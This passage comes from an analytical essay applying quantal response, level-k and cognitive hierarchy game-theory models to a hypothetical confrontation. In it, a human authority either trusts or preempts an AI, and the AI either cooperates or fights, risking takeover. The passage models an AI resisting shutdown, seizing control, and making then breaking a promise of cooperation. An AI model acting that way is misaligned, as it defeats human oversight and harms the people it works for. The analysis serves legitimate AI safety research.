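Perfect players attack with certainty, and errors make attack less likely. But attacking is better whatever the other side does, so at any positive λ each side still attacks more than half the time, and the chance that neither attacks stays below 25%. Goeree and colleagues note more generally that QRE can account for any rate of cooperation below one half in a prisoner's dilemma.

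At λ = 1 each player gets about 1,630 on average, compared with 1,000 under perfect play, because players sometimes hold back by mistake. But when one side holds back, attacking becomes more profitable for the other, because greed (2) is larger than fear (1) in this game.

### The test game

Here errors do more damage. Let *x* be the chance that the human preempts and *f* the chance that the AI fights. From the payoffs in the previous section, preempting is better than trusting by 9*f* − 1, and fighting is better than cooperating by 2.5*x* − 2. If both sides have the same precision, a QRE has to satisfy two equations together:

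*x* = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(9*f* − 1)))

*f* = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2.5*x* − 2))).

| λ | Conflict solution | Peaceful solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | human preempts 86%, AI fights 52% | none |
| 1 | human preempts 99%, AI fights 62% | none |
| 2 | human preempts over 99.9%, AI fights 73% | none |
| 2.5 | human preempts over 99.9%, AI fights 78% | human preempts 10%, AI fights 1.2% |
| 3 | human preempts over 99.9%, AI fights 82% | human preempts 5%, AI fights 0.4% |

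At λ = 1 there is only one equilibrium, and in it the human almost always preempts. The AI submits 38% of the time, because resisting gains it only half a point. Trust and cooperation occur together in about one game in 250, though players who made no errors could achieve this every time.

Peace fails even if the AI starts out certain that the human will trust it. The AI would lose 2 points by fighting, but at λ = 1 it still fights 12% of the time. The human can tolerate a risk of only 11%, so preempting is now very slightly better than trusting, and the human does it 52% of the time. An AI that faces a 52% chance of preemption has much less to lose by fighting, and fights 33% of the time. The human then preempts 88% of the time, which raises the AI's rate of fighting to 55%. This continues until the human preempts 99% of the time and the AI fights 62% of the time.

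As with the householder and the nervous burglar, the two sides can end up fighting even if neither wants a fight or misjudges the other. Most of the fighting in the final result is deliberate, because an AI that expects preemption does better to resist.

The peaceful solution appears once λ passes about 2.1. At that point the human still preempts about 26% of the time and the AI fights nearly 6% of the time. Goeree and colleagues describe the same effect in a game where two people choose how hard to work and the lower effort determines the result. High effort by both is a Nash equilibrium, but with enough noise the high-effort solution disappears because working hard becomes too risky.

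Even when λ is above 2.1, peace is less secure than it would be between perfect players. A third, unstable solution lies between peace and conflict. If players start out expecting a lower chance of preemption than at this solution, their responses to each other lead to peace, and if they expect a higher chance, they end up in conflict. At λ = 2.5 this threshold is 45%, whereas a perfect AI playing a perfect human would keep cooperating at any chance below 80%.

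McKelvey and Palfrey also found a way to choose between Nash equilibria. Their method starts at λ = 0, where everyone picks at random, and follows the solution continuously as λ rises. In almost every game this path leads to a single Nash equilibrium. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* identifies that equilibrium for coordination games with two players and two actions. In the test game the path leads to conflict, because the peaceful solution appears separately and never joins the path. Risk dominance also selected conflict. This is a reason to expect conflict if the two sides begin erratically and become more precise over time, but it doesn't rule out peace between players who have already established it.

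Engineers sometimes want a learning system to have only one equilibrium, because that makes learning more stable. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses a form of QRE as the target for AI agents that learn together, partly because smoothing their responses makes the equilibrium unique. In the test game, however, the unique equilibrium at low precision is conflict.

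### A separate precision for each side

We have no reason to expect a government and an AI system to be equally error-prone. *Quantal Response* argues that error rates should differ even among members of one population, and cites experiments where they did. Giving the human and the AI separate values of λ shows whose errors matter.

Suppose first that the AI never makes errors. It fights only if preemption is more than 80% likely. A human who expects the AI to cooperate loses 1 point by preempting, and so preempts at most half the time, however erratic they are. The AI therefore has no reason to fight, and a peaceful solution exists at every level of human noise. Even in these solutions, a human with a λ of 1 shuts down a perfectly cooperative AI 27% of the time.

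The conflict solution disappears if the human's choices are very noisy (λ below about 0.17), because the human then preempts too unreliably to make fighting worthwhile for an AI that makes no errors.

Now suppose the human is the perfect player. The human trusts only if the AI fights less than one time in nine. An AI that expects trust fights with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2λ)), which is below one in nine only if its λ is above about 1.04. At lower values of λ, conflict is the only equilibrium, even though the human makes no mistakes and both sides would prefer peace.

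If the human also makes errors, the AI has to be more precise still:

| Human's λ | AI's λ must exceed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.64 |
| 2 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 1.55 |
| No errors | 1.04 |

The two sides differ because the human loses far more from misplaced trust than the AI loses from misplaced cooperation. If a takeover left the human with −2 instead of −7, a perfect human could tolerate a 25% chance that the AI fights, and the AI's λ would need to exceed only 0.55. Under perfect play, the same change does not affect either equilibrium.

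### When the AI can see what the human has chosen

In the games so far, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. McKelvey and Palfrey's *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) extends their model to games played in sequence. In this version, called agent QRE, each decision point has its own error-prone decision-maker, and players take into account the errors that they and others may make later.

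The order of moves has a large effect in the test game. Suppose the human decides first, the AI sees the decision, and both have a λ of 1. The AI fights 12% of the time if the human trusts it and 62% of the time if the human preempts. The human's expected payoff is therefore 1.81 from trusting and 1.38 from preempting, and the human trusts 61% of the time. The human trusts and the AI cooperates in 53% of games, compared with 0.4% when the AI can't see the human's decision. The AI is as error-prone as before, but it no longer fights out of worry about a preemption it can't see.

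This works only if the AI can see the human's decision and the human can't reverse it. If an authority says it trusts the AI but can still switch it off, the AI has to guess what the authority will do next.

### Small risks over many steps

A confrontation will probably involve more than one decision. If an AI can choose to fight at every step, even a solution in which it is very unlikely to fight at any one step can carry a large total risk.

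If the human makes no errors and the AI has a λ of 2.5, well above 1.04, the human always trusts the AI. At each step, the AI fights by mistake with a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(5)), or 0.67%. The chance that it never fights in 100 independent steps is 0.9933<sup>100</sup>, or about 51%. So the chance of at least one attack is about 49%, even though trusting the AI is clearly the right choice at each step.

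To bring the risk below 1%, the AI's precision, λ, would have to be about 4.6 over 100 steps and about 6.9 over 10,000 steps. The required λ rises slowly because, under the logit formula, the probability of an error that lowers the AI's payoff falls exponentially as λ rises. A different formula could require much greater precision.

All this assumes that the errors are independent. If the AI's "error" is really a hidden preference that stays the same from one step to the next, then a system that cooperates at the first step will probably go on cooperating, and the risk over 100 steps could be close to the 0.67% for a single step. Copies of one system may also share their errors, whereas ordinary QRE assumes that different players' errors are independent. Zhao and colleagues relaxed this assumption by combining QRE with correlated equilibrium, in which players' choices can depend on related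 signals.

### How slight doubt becomes general attack

Economists had studied a very similar spiral without assuming that players make mistakes. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building but can only guess the other's. At almost every possible cost, a government would prefer that neither built, but would build if it expected the other to. There is a small chance that its cost is so low that it would build whatever the other did.

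To see how this small chance spreads, suppose that a government loses 12 if only its rival has the new weapons and gains 0.1 if only it has them, and that its cost of building is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. There is a 1% chance that a government's cost is below 0.1, in which case it always builds. Because its rival might be such a government, a government does better to build at any cost up to about 0.22, which raises the chance that it builds to 2.2%. That higher chance makes building worthwhile at slightly higher costs, so the chance rises to 3.6%, then 5.3%. By the eighteenth round of this reasoning, a government builds whatever its cost.

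Baliga and Sjöström show exactly when this happens. Let *F*(*c*) be the chance that a government's cost is at most *c*, and *d* the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival. If *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* for every possible cost, an arms race is certain in the only equilibrium, no matter how rare the governments that would always build are. If low costs are uncommon enough that this condition fails, the spread can stop partway, and an equilibrium with some restraint exists. The spread can't take hold if everyone knows what one of the two governments wants.

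When QRE's errors are read as private shocks to payoffs, the test game closely resembles this model. At λ = 1, the AI would fight even a fully trusting human in 12% of cases. These cases correspond to the governments that always build, and the fear they cause destroys the peaceful solution. At λ = 2.5, such cases fall to 0.67%, and the spread of fear stops with the AI fighting 1.2% of the time.

Researchers disagree about what drives such spirals. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Baliga and Sjöström discuss, blamed irrationality, since rational players who knew they were in an assurance game ought to be able to avoid an arms race. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, uncertainty about what the other side wants is enough to cause a spiral, even though everyone is rational.

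The difference affects whether talking helps. Baliga and Sjöström let the governments exchange messages that nobody can enforce. There is an equilibrium in which these messages carry information, even though every government wants its rival to disarm and would say whatever achieved that. Governments with high costs of building weapons send a friendly message and mean it. Those with the lowest costs send the same message and build anyway, as Hitler did after signing a naval treaty with Britain in 1935. Governments in between send a hostile message, because they most want to know what the other will do. Two hostile messages lead to restraint, while a hostile message and a friendly one lead both sides to build.

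Once both governments have sent friendly messages, each can rule out that the other is an in-between type. The resulting gap between the remaining types stops fear from spreading. If governments that always build weapons are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

Baliga and Sjöström point out that communication wouldn't work as a remedy in a prisoner's dilemma. It also wouldn't work for another danger that Schelling studied, in which a faulty warning system causes an attack nobody intended. So communication could help if an AI is unpredictable because humans can't observe its aims, but if the cause is malfunctions, an honest statement of its intentions wouldn't make it safer.

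Fear of being attacked doesn't always make a side more aggressive, either. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find that aggression encourages aggression when conflict does little damage and striking first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a side that expects aggression tends to back down. The test game is of the first kind, because each side's gain from attacking rises with the chance that the other attacks. If resisting preemption were disastrous for the AI, a more erratic human would make the AI more likely to back down.

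*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) quotes an argument by Jebari and Asker about contact between civilizations, that such a trap would disappear if each party assumed that the other was unlikely to attack. In QRE, players can't simply choose to assume this, because their beliefs have to be correct. In the test game at λ = 1, a human who assumed that the AI was unlikely to fight would be wrong too often to keep trusting it.

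### Can QRE be wrong?

The most serious criticism of QRE is that it may explain too much. Haile and colleagues proved that QRE can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any single game if the analyst can freely choose the distribution of the shocks, as long as every action has some chance of occurring. This holds even if the shocks must average zero and be independent across actions, or if they must have identical distributions but may be correlated.

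An analyst who can choose any distribution for the payoff shocks can fit a QRE to any frequency of fighting, even if the shocks must average zero. For example, suppose an AI facing a fully trusting human gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by fighting. The payoff from cooperating has no shock, while the shock to fighting adds 3 with a probability of 90% and subtracts 27 with a probability of 10%. This shock averages zero, but the AI fights 90% of the time, because fighting then pays 4.

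Haile and colleagues conclude that a good fit in one game is little evidence for QRE unless the analyst has restricted the shocks beforehand, but they don't conclude that QRE is false. They recommend keeping the distribution of shocks the same across several related games and checking whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, wrote in reply to an earlier draft of that paper. They agree that QRE needs restrictions, and propose four that apply directly to how players respond:

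- Every action has some chance of occurring.
- Small changes in payoffs don't cause jumps in behaviour.
- A player chooses an action more often if its expected payoff rises and nothing else changes.
- A player chooses an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff.

The last condition rules out the rigged example, and the logit formula satisfies all four.

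In the test game, only about 27% of all combinations of *x* and *f* satisfy these conditions. The human must trust more than half the time if the AI fights less than one time in nine, and preempt more than half the time if the AI fights more often than that. The AI must cooperate more than half the time if the probability of preemption is below 80%, and fight more than half the time if it is above 80%. For example, a human authority that mostly trusted an AI that fought 20% of the time would contradict every regular QRE, whatever the precision of either side.

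But with a separate λ for each side, the logit model can produce any combination strictly inside that 27%, whereas a single shared λ allows only a few thin curves. Separate values make it possible to ask whose errors matter, but they also make the model harder to refute. A forecaster who wants to use them therefore has to measure them in other games first, rather than fit them to the confrontation itself.

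Some predictions hold for a wide range of response formulas. Holt and Palfrey (2022), in *Bilateral Conflict*, analyse an attacker with two methods and a defender who tries to guard against the one the attacker will use. Suppose one method becomes more effective by the same amount against both defences. In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker uses it as often as before, because the defender guards against it more. In any QRE of the kind they consider, the attacker uses it more often. Evidence could contradict this prediction, which doesn't depend on the value of λ.

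The logit formula also has a weakness when the stakes are high. Multiplying every payoff in the test game by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so players who were very erratic at λ = 1 would behave as if λ were 10, and peace would be an equilibrium again. Using the formula therefore means assuming that people and machines become much more careful when more is at stake. In their 2005 paper, Goeree and colleagues doubt that this is always right. A 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars, and they cite an experiment in which raising the payoffs didn't make choices less variable. They also describe a rule based on ratios of payoffs instead of differences, under which multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the choice probabilities.

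*M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2018) proposes a looser theory, which requires only that players choose better actions more often, without a formula for how much more often. Players' beliefs can be wrong, as long as they rank the actions in the same order as correct beliefs would. In the test game, a human could believe that the AI fights 2% of the time when it really fights 10% of the time, because trusting is the better choice in both cases.

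The drawback of M equilibrium is that it predicts a region of behaviour instead of a point. *S Equilibrium* (2023) argues that these regions can be unrealistically large even in simple games, since they have to include players who choose at random. In the test game, the regions cover the same 27% of combinations as regular QRE. The peaceful region includes every case in which the human preempts up to half the time and the AI fights up to one time in nine. That range is too wide for an authority to judge how much danger it is in.

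## Players who think only a few steps ahead, modelled by level-k and cognitive hierarchy

In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players choose with errors but have correct beliefs about each other. In level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, everyone above the lowest level takes the best action given their beliefs, but those beliefs are too simple. Crawford and colleagues find these models a more believable account of how people think in an unfamiliar game. A QRE is even harder to work out than a Nash equilibrium.

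### Guessing what the others will guess

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people each choose a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average won 20 German marks. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone chooses 0, because if the average were any higher, someone could do better by choosing a lower number.

Suppose instead that a player gives the others no thought and picks at random, which gives 50 on average. This is level 0. A level-1 player expects the others to average 50 and picks two thirds of that, about 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33 and so picks 22. In general, a player at level *k* chooses

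*a*<sub>*k*</sub> = the best response to *a*<sub>*k*−1</sub>,

which in this game is 50 × (2/3)<sup>*k*</sup>. In Nagel's first round the average was 36.7, almost half the choices were close to the level-1 or level-2 guess, and nobody chose 0.

Stahl and Wilson arrived at similar models by having people play games with payoff tables. *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (1994) combined limited depth of reasoning with errors. *On Players Models of Other Players* (1995) described five types of player who differ in what they believe about the other players.

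The level-2 player in the guessing game is making an odd assumption, which is that everybody else is at exactly level 1. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player allow for all the levels below their own. They assume that the levels in the population follow a Poisson distribution, so that the share of players at level *k* is

*f*(*k*) = e<sup>−τ</sup>τ<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!,

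where τ is the average level. With τ = 2, about 14% of players are at level 0, 27% at level 1, 27% at level 2, 18% at level 3 and 14% higher up. Camerer and colleagues chose this distribution because each further step puts more strain on working memory, so the ratio of players at one level to players at the level below should shrink as the levels rise. In a Poisson distribution that ratio is τ/*k*.

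A player at level *k* knows the relative sizes of the groups below but doesn't realise that anyone thinks as hard as they do. They believe that the share of players at a lower level *h* is

*g*<sub>*k*</sub>(*h*) = *f*(*h*) / (*f*(0) + *f*(1) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)).

In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) calculate that with τ = 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. In the guessing game, these opponents' guesses average 40, so the player picks 26.7 instead of the 22.2 that level-k predicts.

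The two models' predictions differ more at higher levels. A very deep level-k thinker picks a number close to 0, which loses badly against real people. A very deep thinker in the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 picks about 22, two thirds of the population average of 33.5. Players' beliefs about others become more accurate at higher levels of the cognitive hierarchy, whereas in level-k they eventually become less accurate.

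### The prisoner's dilemma

Neither model makes much difference to the prediction for Salib and Goldstein's first game. The figures from here on follow from the payoff tables and the models' formulas, and no published study reports them. A level-1 player expects the other side to attack half the time, so attacking yields 3,000 on average and ignoring yields 1,500, and the player attacks. A level-2 player expects a certain attack and also attacks, because attacking then yields 1,000 and ignoring yields 0. Players at every higher level attack for the same reason.

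This happens because attacking is a dominant action. Thinking harder about the other side can change a player's expectations, but attacking is the better choice under all of them. How level 0 behaves therefore makes no difference to what higher-level players choose. Only level-0 players ever hold back, so in a population with τ = 2 the chance that neither side attacks is below 0.5%. QRE gave a much higher chance of peace in this game (5% at λ = 1), because in that model every player sometimes holds back by mistake.

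It also means that a prisoner's dilemma can't reveal how deeply someone thinks. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses fifteen games to measure how deeply language models think, and one of them happens to have the same payoffs as Salib and Goldstein's game, in thousands. A model that always attacks in that game could be at level 1 or any higher level.

### Level-k in the test game

In the test game, neither side has a dominant action, so depth of reasoning matters a great deal. The human does better by preempting if the chance that the AI fights is above 1/9, and the AI does better by fighting if the chance of preemption is above 80%.

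If level-0 players on both sides choose at random, a level-1 human expects the AI to fight half the time. The human therefore preempts, because preempting yields 1.5 on average and trusting the AI yields −2. A level-1 AI expects the human to preempt half the time, but it still cooperates because cooperating yields 1.5 on average and fighting yields 0.75.

A level-2 human expects a level-1 AI, which cooperates, so the human trusts it. A level-2 AI expects a level-1 human, who preempts, so the AI fights. At level 3, each side responds to the other's level-2 choice by returning to its own level-1 choice, and the choices keep alternating at higher levels.

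| Level | Human | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | preempts | cooperates |
| 2 | trusts | fights |
| 3 | preempts | cooperates |
| 4 | trusts | fights |

What happens therefore depends on which levels meet. The human's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | AI at level 1 or 3 | AI at level 2 or 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Human at level 1 or 3** | preempts a system that would have cooperated: 2, 0 | conflict: 1, 0.5 |
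| **Human at level 2 or 4** | peace: 3, 3 | takeover: −7, 1 |

When two level-2 players meet, the human trusts and the AI fights. This is the worst outcome for the human. It isn't an equilibrium, because the human would want to preempt if they knew the AI would fight, and the AI would want to cooperate if it knew the human would trust. Each player correctly works out how a level-1 opponent would behave, but their opponent is actually level-2.

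The takeover also occurs in a game where the AI's incentive to fight a trusting human is −2. Saklakov treats a negative incentive as the condition under which peace can hold, but he assumes that both sides are rational and that each knows the other's incentives and knows that the other knows them. Here the AI fights only because it wrongly expects the human to preempt it.

Peace occurs only when the human reasons at an even level and the AI at an odd one, so two sides at the same level never reach it. Crawford and colleagues find the same pattern in a game where two firms each want to enter a market that has room for only one. They describe successful coordination between level-k players as an accidental but statistically predictable by-product of the rules the players follow.

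The pattern alternates because the two level-1 players pick actions that belong to different equilibria. Preempting belongs to the conflict equilibrium and cooperating to the peaceful one. The market-entry game also alternates because both firms enter at level 1, and each firm's entry belongs to a different equilibrium. This can't happen in an assurance game where both sides have the same payoffs, because both level-1 players pick the same action, and both choosing it is an equilibrium. Camerer and colleagues show that with two players this is the risk-dominant equilibrium, and that everyone above level 1 chooses the same action. In the householder and burglar game, for instance, each side shoots at level 1 and every higher level.

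An observer who sees a human authority preempt in the test game can't tell whether it was thinking one step ahead or three. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) argue in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* that this is a general problem. When players choose from a limited set of whole numbers, a chain of best responses must eventually either settle on one choice or repeat in a cycle. In a simple bargaining game they analyse, a level-2 player makes the same demand as a player who isn't thinking at all.

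### The cognitive hierarchy in the test game

The cognitive hierarchy model gives much more uniform predictions. With τ = 2 and a random level 0 again, the level-1 human still preempts and the level-1 AI still cooperates, because a level-1 player has only level 0 to think about.

A level-2 human now expects one AI in three to be at level 0 and the other two at level 1. Only level-0 AIs fight, and they do so half the time, so the chance of a fight is 1/6, or about 17%. That is more than the 11% the human can tolerate. The expected payoff is 1.83 from preempting and 1.33 from trusting, so the level-2 human preempts.

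A level-2 AI expects one in three humans to act at random and the other two to preempt. This makes the chance of preemption 5/6, or 83%, just above the AI's 80% threshold for fighting. Its expected payoff is 0.58 from fighting and 0.5 from cooperating, so it fights.

Humans preempt from level 1 up and AIs fight from level 2 up, so both sides play the conflict equilibrium from level 2 onwards. Camerer and colleagues prove that, in general, once a level reaches an equilibrium strategy, every higher level plays it too, because the extra opponents they consider only add to the reasons for playing it.

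When level-0 players are included, the human preempts 93% of the time and the AI fights 66% of the time. For a fair comparison, the level-k figures in the table use the same share of players at each level, so the two models differ only in the players' beliefs.

| Outcome | Level-k | Cognitive hierarchy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human trusts, AI cooperates | 25% | 2% |
| Human trusts, AI fights | 19% | 4% |
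| Human preempts, AI cooperates | 31% | 32% |
| Human preempts, AI fights | 25% | 62% |

The two models disagree only because they give the level-2 human different beliefs. In level-k, this person assumes that no AI acts at random, and so feels safe. In the cognitive hierarchy, they allow for AIs that do, and a takeover would be so harmful that a one-in-six risk is enough to make them preempt. Their preemption is also why higher-level AIs keep fighting.

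A level-2 player expects a share 1/(1 + τ) of opponents to be level 0. The level-2 human trusts only if τ is above 3.5, and the level-2 AI fights only if τ is above 1.5. Between these values, both sides lock into conflict at level 2. At τ = 1.5, the value Camerer and colleagues suggest for predicting new games, the level-2 AI is indifferent between fighting and cooperating.

As players think more steps ahead, the chance of peace first falls and then rises. It is 21% at τ = 0.5, when most players choose at random, 2% at τ = 2, and 10% at τ = 4, when some humans have begun to trust.

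Crawford and colleagues suspect that people stop at low levels mainly because they don't expect others to go further, and not because they can't, though the evidence isn't conclusive. If they are right, a player's level depends as much on its opinion of the other side as on its own ability, so a very capable AI would not necessarily play at a high level. An AI that knew exactly how often humans preempted would still fight if they did so 93% of the time, as in the cognitive hierarchy model, but would cooperate if they did so 56% of the time, as in the level-k model. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008) explain in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* that Stahl and Wilson had a similar type, a "worldly" player who responds to how people really play.

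### What level 0 does

All these results assume that a level-0 player, one who isn't thinking, picks at random. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (2018) points out that every model of this kind needs a description of level 0 to predict anything. Camerer and colleagues call their random level 0 a placeholder.

Level 0 matters even if no such player exists. Crawford and colleagues report that researchers usually estimate the share of real level-0 players as zero or small. They interpret level 0 as a level-1 player's naive first guess about how the opponent will behave. A level-2 player assumes the opponent is making that guess, and so on up the levels.

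People confronting an AI might well start from a different first guess, such as that the AI is docile, which Goldstein expects many of them to assume. Suppose level 0 is peaceful on both sides, so that the human trusts and the AI cooperates. A level-1 human expects cooperation and so trusts, and a level-1 AI expects trust and so cooperates. This is an equilibrium, so every higher level does the same, and both models predict peace with certainty. By the same reasoning, both predict conflict with certainty if level 0 is hostile on both sides.

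Intermediate cases are less clear-cut. Suppose the level-0 human always trusts but the level-0 AI fights 15% of the time. A level-1 human then preempts, because that is slightly too often for trusting to be the better choice.

In level-k, this one reaction restarts the alternating pattern. In the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 2, the level-2 human believes that two in three AIs are at level 1 and cooperate, so the human sees only a 5% chance of a fight and goes back to trusting. The level-2 AI expects preemption 67% of the time but keeps cooperating, and all players at higher levels stay peaceful.

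| Level 0 | Chance of peace, level-k | Chance of peace, cognitive hierarchy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides random | 25% | 2% |
| Human trusts, AI fights 15% of the time | 31% | 71% |
| Both sides peaceful | 100% | 100% |
| Both sides hostile | 0% | 0% |

The cognitive hierarchy model gives more weight than level-k does to the assumed behaviour of level-0 players, so whether it is more pessimistic than level-k depends on what that behaviour is. An analyst who chooses the level-0 behaviour after seeing how a confrontation turned out could explain almost any result, just as an analyst using QRE could by choosing the distribution of the shocks.

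Researchers have some conventions for choosing level-0 behaviour beforehand. If one action's label stands out, they assume that level-0 players favour that action. For games where players can send messages, Crawford has proposed a level-0 sender who tells the truth and a level-0 receiver who believes the message.

In the test game, that convention would make a promise effective. If an AI announces that it will cooperate, a level-1 human believes the promise and trusts the AI. A level-1 AI expects the human to believe the promise, and keeps it because the AI's payoff is 3 from cooperating with a trusting human and 1 from a takeover. Both sides reach the peaceful equilibrium immediately and stay there.

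But if a takeover were worth 4 to the AI, a level-1 AI would make the same promise and break it. Level-1 humans would believe the promise, while level-2 humans would preempt because they would expect the AI to break it. A human who wasn't sure what a takeover was worth to the AI would learn little from hearing the promise, since the AI would make it in both games.

The definition of level 0 also determines what the higher levels mean. In one study that Crawford and colleagues describe, level-0 managers of internet companies maximise their profits as if they had no competitors. This already requires calculation, so in some respects these managers resemble level-1 players in other studies. A player classed as level 2 in one experiment might therefore be classed as level 3 in another.

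### Limited depth combined with errors

Level-k also doesn't account for how much is at stake. Suppose a takeover left the human with −2 instead of −7, the change that made peace risk-dominant. Level-k players at every level would choose as before, because preempting is still the better response to a random AI. Crawford and colleagues suggest adding errors that depend on payoffs, although they doubt that this would solve the problem completely.

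The cognitive hierarchy does respond to the change. The level-2 human can now accept a 17% risk and trusts the AI, which raises the chance of peace from 2% to 22%. It also raises the chance of a takeover from 4% to 11%, because the level-2 AI still expects preemption and fights. However, the players still switch abruptly between actions. In the original game, the level-2 AI fights for an advantage of 0.08 points as reliably as it would for 1,000.

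Several models therefore combine limited depth with the logit formula from QRE. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, set them out side by side. The earliest is Stahl and Wilson's 1994 model, which Wright and Leyton-Brown call quantal level-k. It has levels 0, 1 and 2, and five parameters:

- α<sub>1</sub> and α<sub>2</sub> are the shares of players at levels 1 and 2, with the rest at level 0.
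- λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> are the precisions with which level-1 and level-2 players choose.
- λ<sub>1(2)</sub> is the precision that level-2 players *think* level-1 players have.

The last of these has the most interesting effect in the test game. Suppose a level-2 human has a precision of 5. If they think a level-1 AI also has a precision of 5, they expect it to fight only 2% of the time, and they trust it in 98% of cases. If they think its precision is 1, they expect it to fight 32% of the time, and they nearly always preempt. They switch from mostly preempting to mostly trusting when they think the AI's precision is about 2.8. Doubling the human's own precision makes them make the same choice more reliably, but to move from preempting to trusting, they have to believe the AI is more precise.

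Stahl and Wilson preferred to interpret a low λ<sub>1(2)</sub> as meaning that the level-2 player allows for some level-0 players among the opponents. Under that interpretation, their level-2 player is already close to the level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy model.

Some level-k models use a simpler kind of error: each player departs from the best response with a fixed probability, but expects no one else to do so. The alternating pattern persists in these models because a level-2 human still believes that a level-1 AI never fights. The pattern largely disappears when players take each other's errors into account. If everyone has a precision of 1 and knows it, humans preempt 97% of the time at level 1, 87% at level 2 and 99% at level 3.

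Quantal cognitive hierarchy needs fewer parameters. Its simplest form, which Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend for predicting games that people play once, has only two. The average level, τ, determines the share of players at each level and what each player expects of the others, while λ determines how strongly all players favour actions with higher expected payoffs. As λ approaches infinity, the model becomes the ordinary cognitive hierarchy. A later version, in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016), sets the share of level-0 players separately and replaces their random play with more plausible behaviour.

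Rogers and colleagues combine the two kinds of limit in a model called truncated QRE. A player at level *k* has a precision of γ*k*, where γ is the precision gained with each step, so players who think further ahead also make fewer errors. The average level is again τ. Each player has correct beliefs about the relative numbers of less skilled players but can't imagine anyone equally or more skilled. If γ is very large, everyone above level 0 best-responds, and the model again reduces to the cognitive hierarchy.

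In Goeree and Holt's noisy introspection model, which Wright and Leyton-Brown also describe, every player can think indefinitely far ahead, but each further step is less precise. A player's own choice has precision λ<sub>0</sub>, their belief about the opponent's choice has precision λ<sub>0</sub>/*t*, their belief about what the opponent expects from them has precision λ<sub>0</sub>/*t*², and so on, with *t* greater than 1. Eventually the beliefs are so imprecise that they amount to random guesses. The model therefore needs no separate assumption about level 0, although in effect it has a random level 0 built in.

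The table applies these models to the test game. Level-0 players choose at random, as is usual, and the average level τ is 2 in the models that use one.

| Model | Human preempts | AI fights | Peace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 93% | 66% | 2% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, λ = 1 | 89% | 47% | 6% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, λ = 2.5 | 92% | 46% | 4% |
| Truncated QRE, γ = 1 | 92% | 52% | 4% |
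| Noisy introspection, λ<sub>0</sub> = 1, *t* = 2 | 96% | 52% | 2% |

Errors make the AI fight less often, mainly because the level-2 AI becomes nearly indifferent to a difference of a few hundredths of a point. Errors hardly change how often the human preempts, because the human has far more to lose from misplaced trust.

At λ = 2.5, QRE had both a peaceful and a conflict solution. Quantal cognitive hierarchy has only one, because it builds each level on the one below instead of solving for a fixed point. That solution is conflict when level 0 plays randomly, but it would be peace most of the time if level 0 were peaceful and λ and τ were unchanged.

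## What experiments with people say about the models

The models predict different rates of peace in the test game, and none of them gives a number until an analyst supplies λ or τ. Experiments with people show which models predict human choices best and provide estimates of these parameters. The estimates vary a good deal from one kind of game to another, so an estimate taken from one kind may not suit another.

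### Games that people play once

Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled ten published datasets of people playing unrepeated two-player games, with 142 games and 13,863 choices in total. They fitted each model to nine tenths of the games and tested it on the rest, so that a flexible model couldn't score well just by fitting noise.

Nash equilibrium predicted people's choices badly. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that somebody chose. Wright and Leyton-Brown could keep the theory in the comparison only by letting its players choose at random some of the time, and it fit the data best when they chose at random well over half the time.

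QRE beat level-k and the cognitive hierarchy on some datasets and lost to them on others, including the pooled data. Stahl and Wilson's quantal level-k, which includes both errors and limited depth of reasoning, generally beat all three. The two-parameter quantal cognitive hierarchy did slightly better than quantal level-k on the pooled data. This suggests that people both make errors and reason to a limited depth, and that modelling one does not account for the other.

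On the games held back for testing, the quantal cognitive hierarchy model gave people's actual choices a probability about 10<sup>110</sup> times higher than random guessing did. The advantage is only roughly 20% per choice, because each held-out tenth contains about 1,400 choices. People facing the same game choose differently, so even a perfect forecast of what share of people pick each option would leave any one person's choice hard to guess.

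The estimates of τ, the average level of reasoning, were also surprisingly low. Camerer and colleagues had suggested a value of 1.5 for new games. They called it an "omnibus guess", though later researchers often cited it as a finding. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated τ at between 0.70 and 0.76 for the ordinary cognitive hierarchy model.

The lower value changes the prediction for the test game. If both sides had a τ of 0.73, the human would preempt 76% of the time and the AI would fight 24% of the time. The most common outcome, at 58%, would be the shutdown of a system that would have cooperated. Just above τ = 1.5, the AI starts to fight from level 2 up, and open conflict becomes the most common outcome, at about half of all games. (These figures come from the test game's payoffs, as do the other test-game figures below.)

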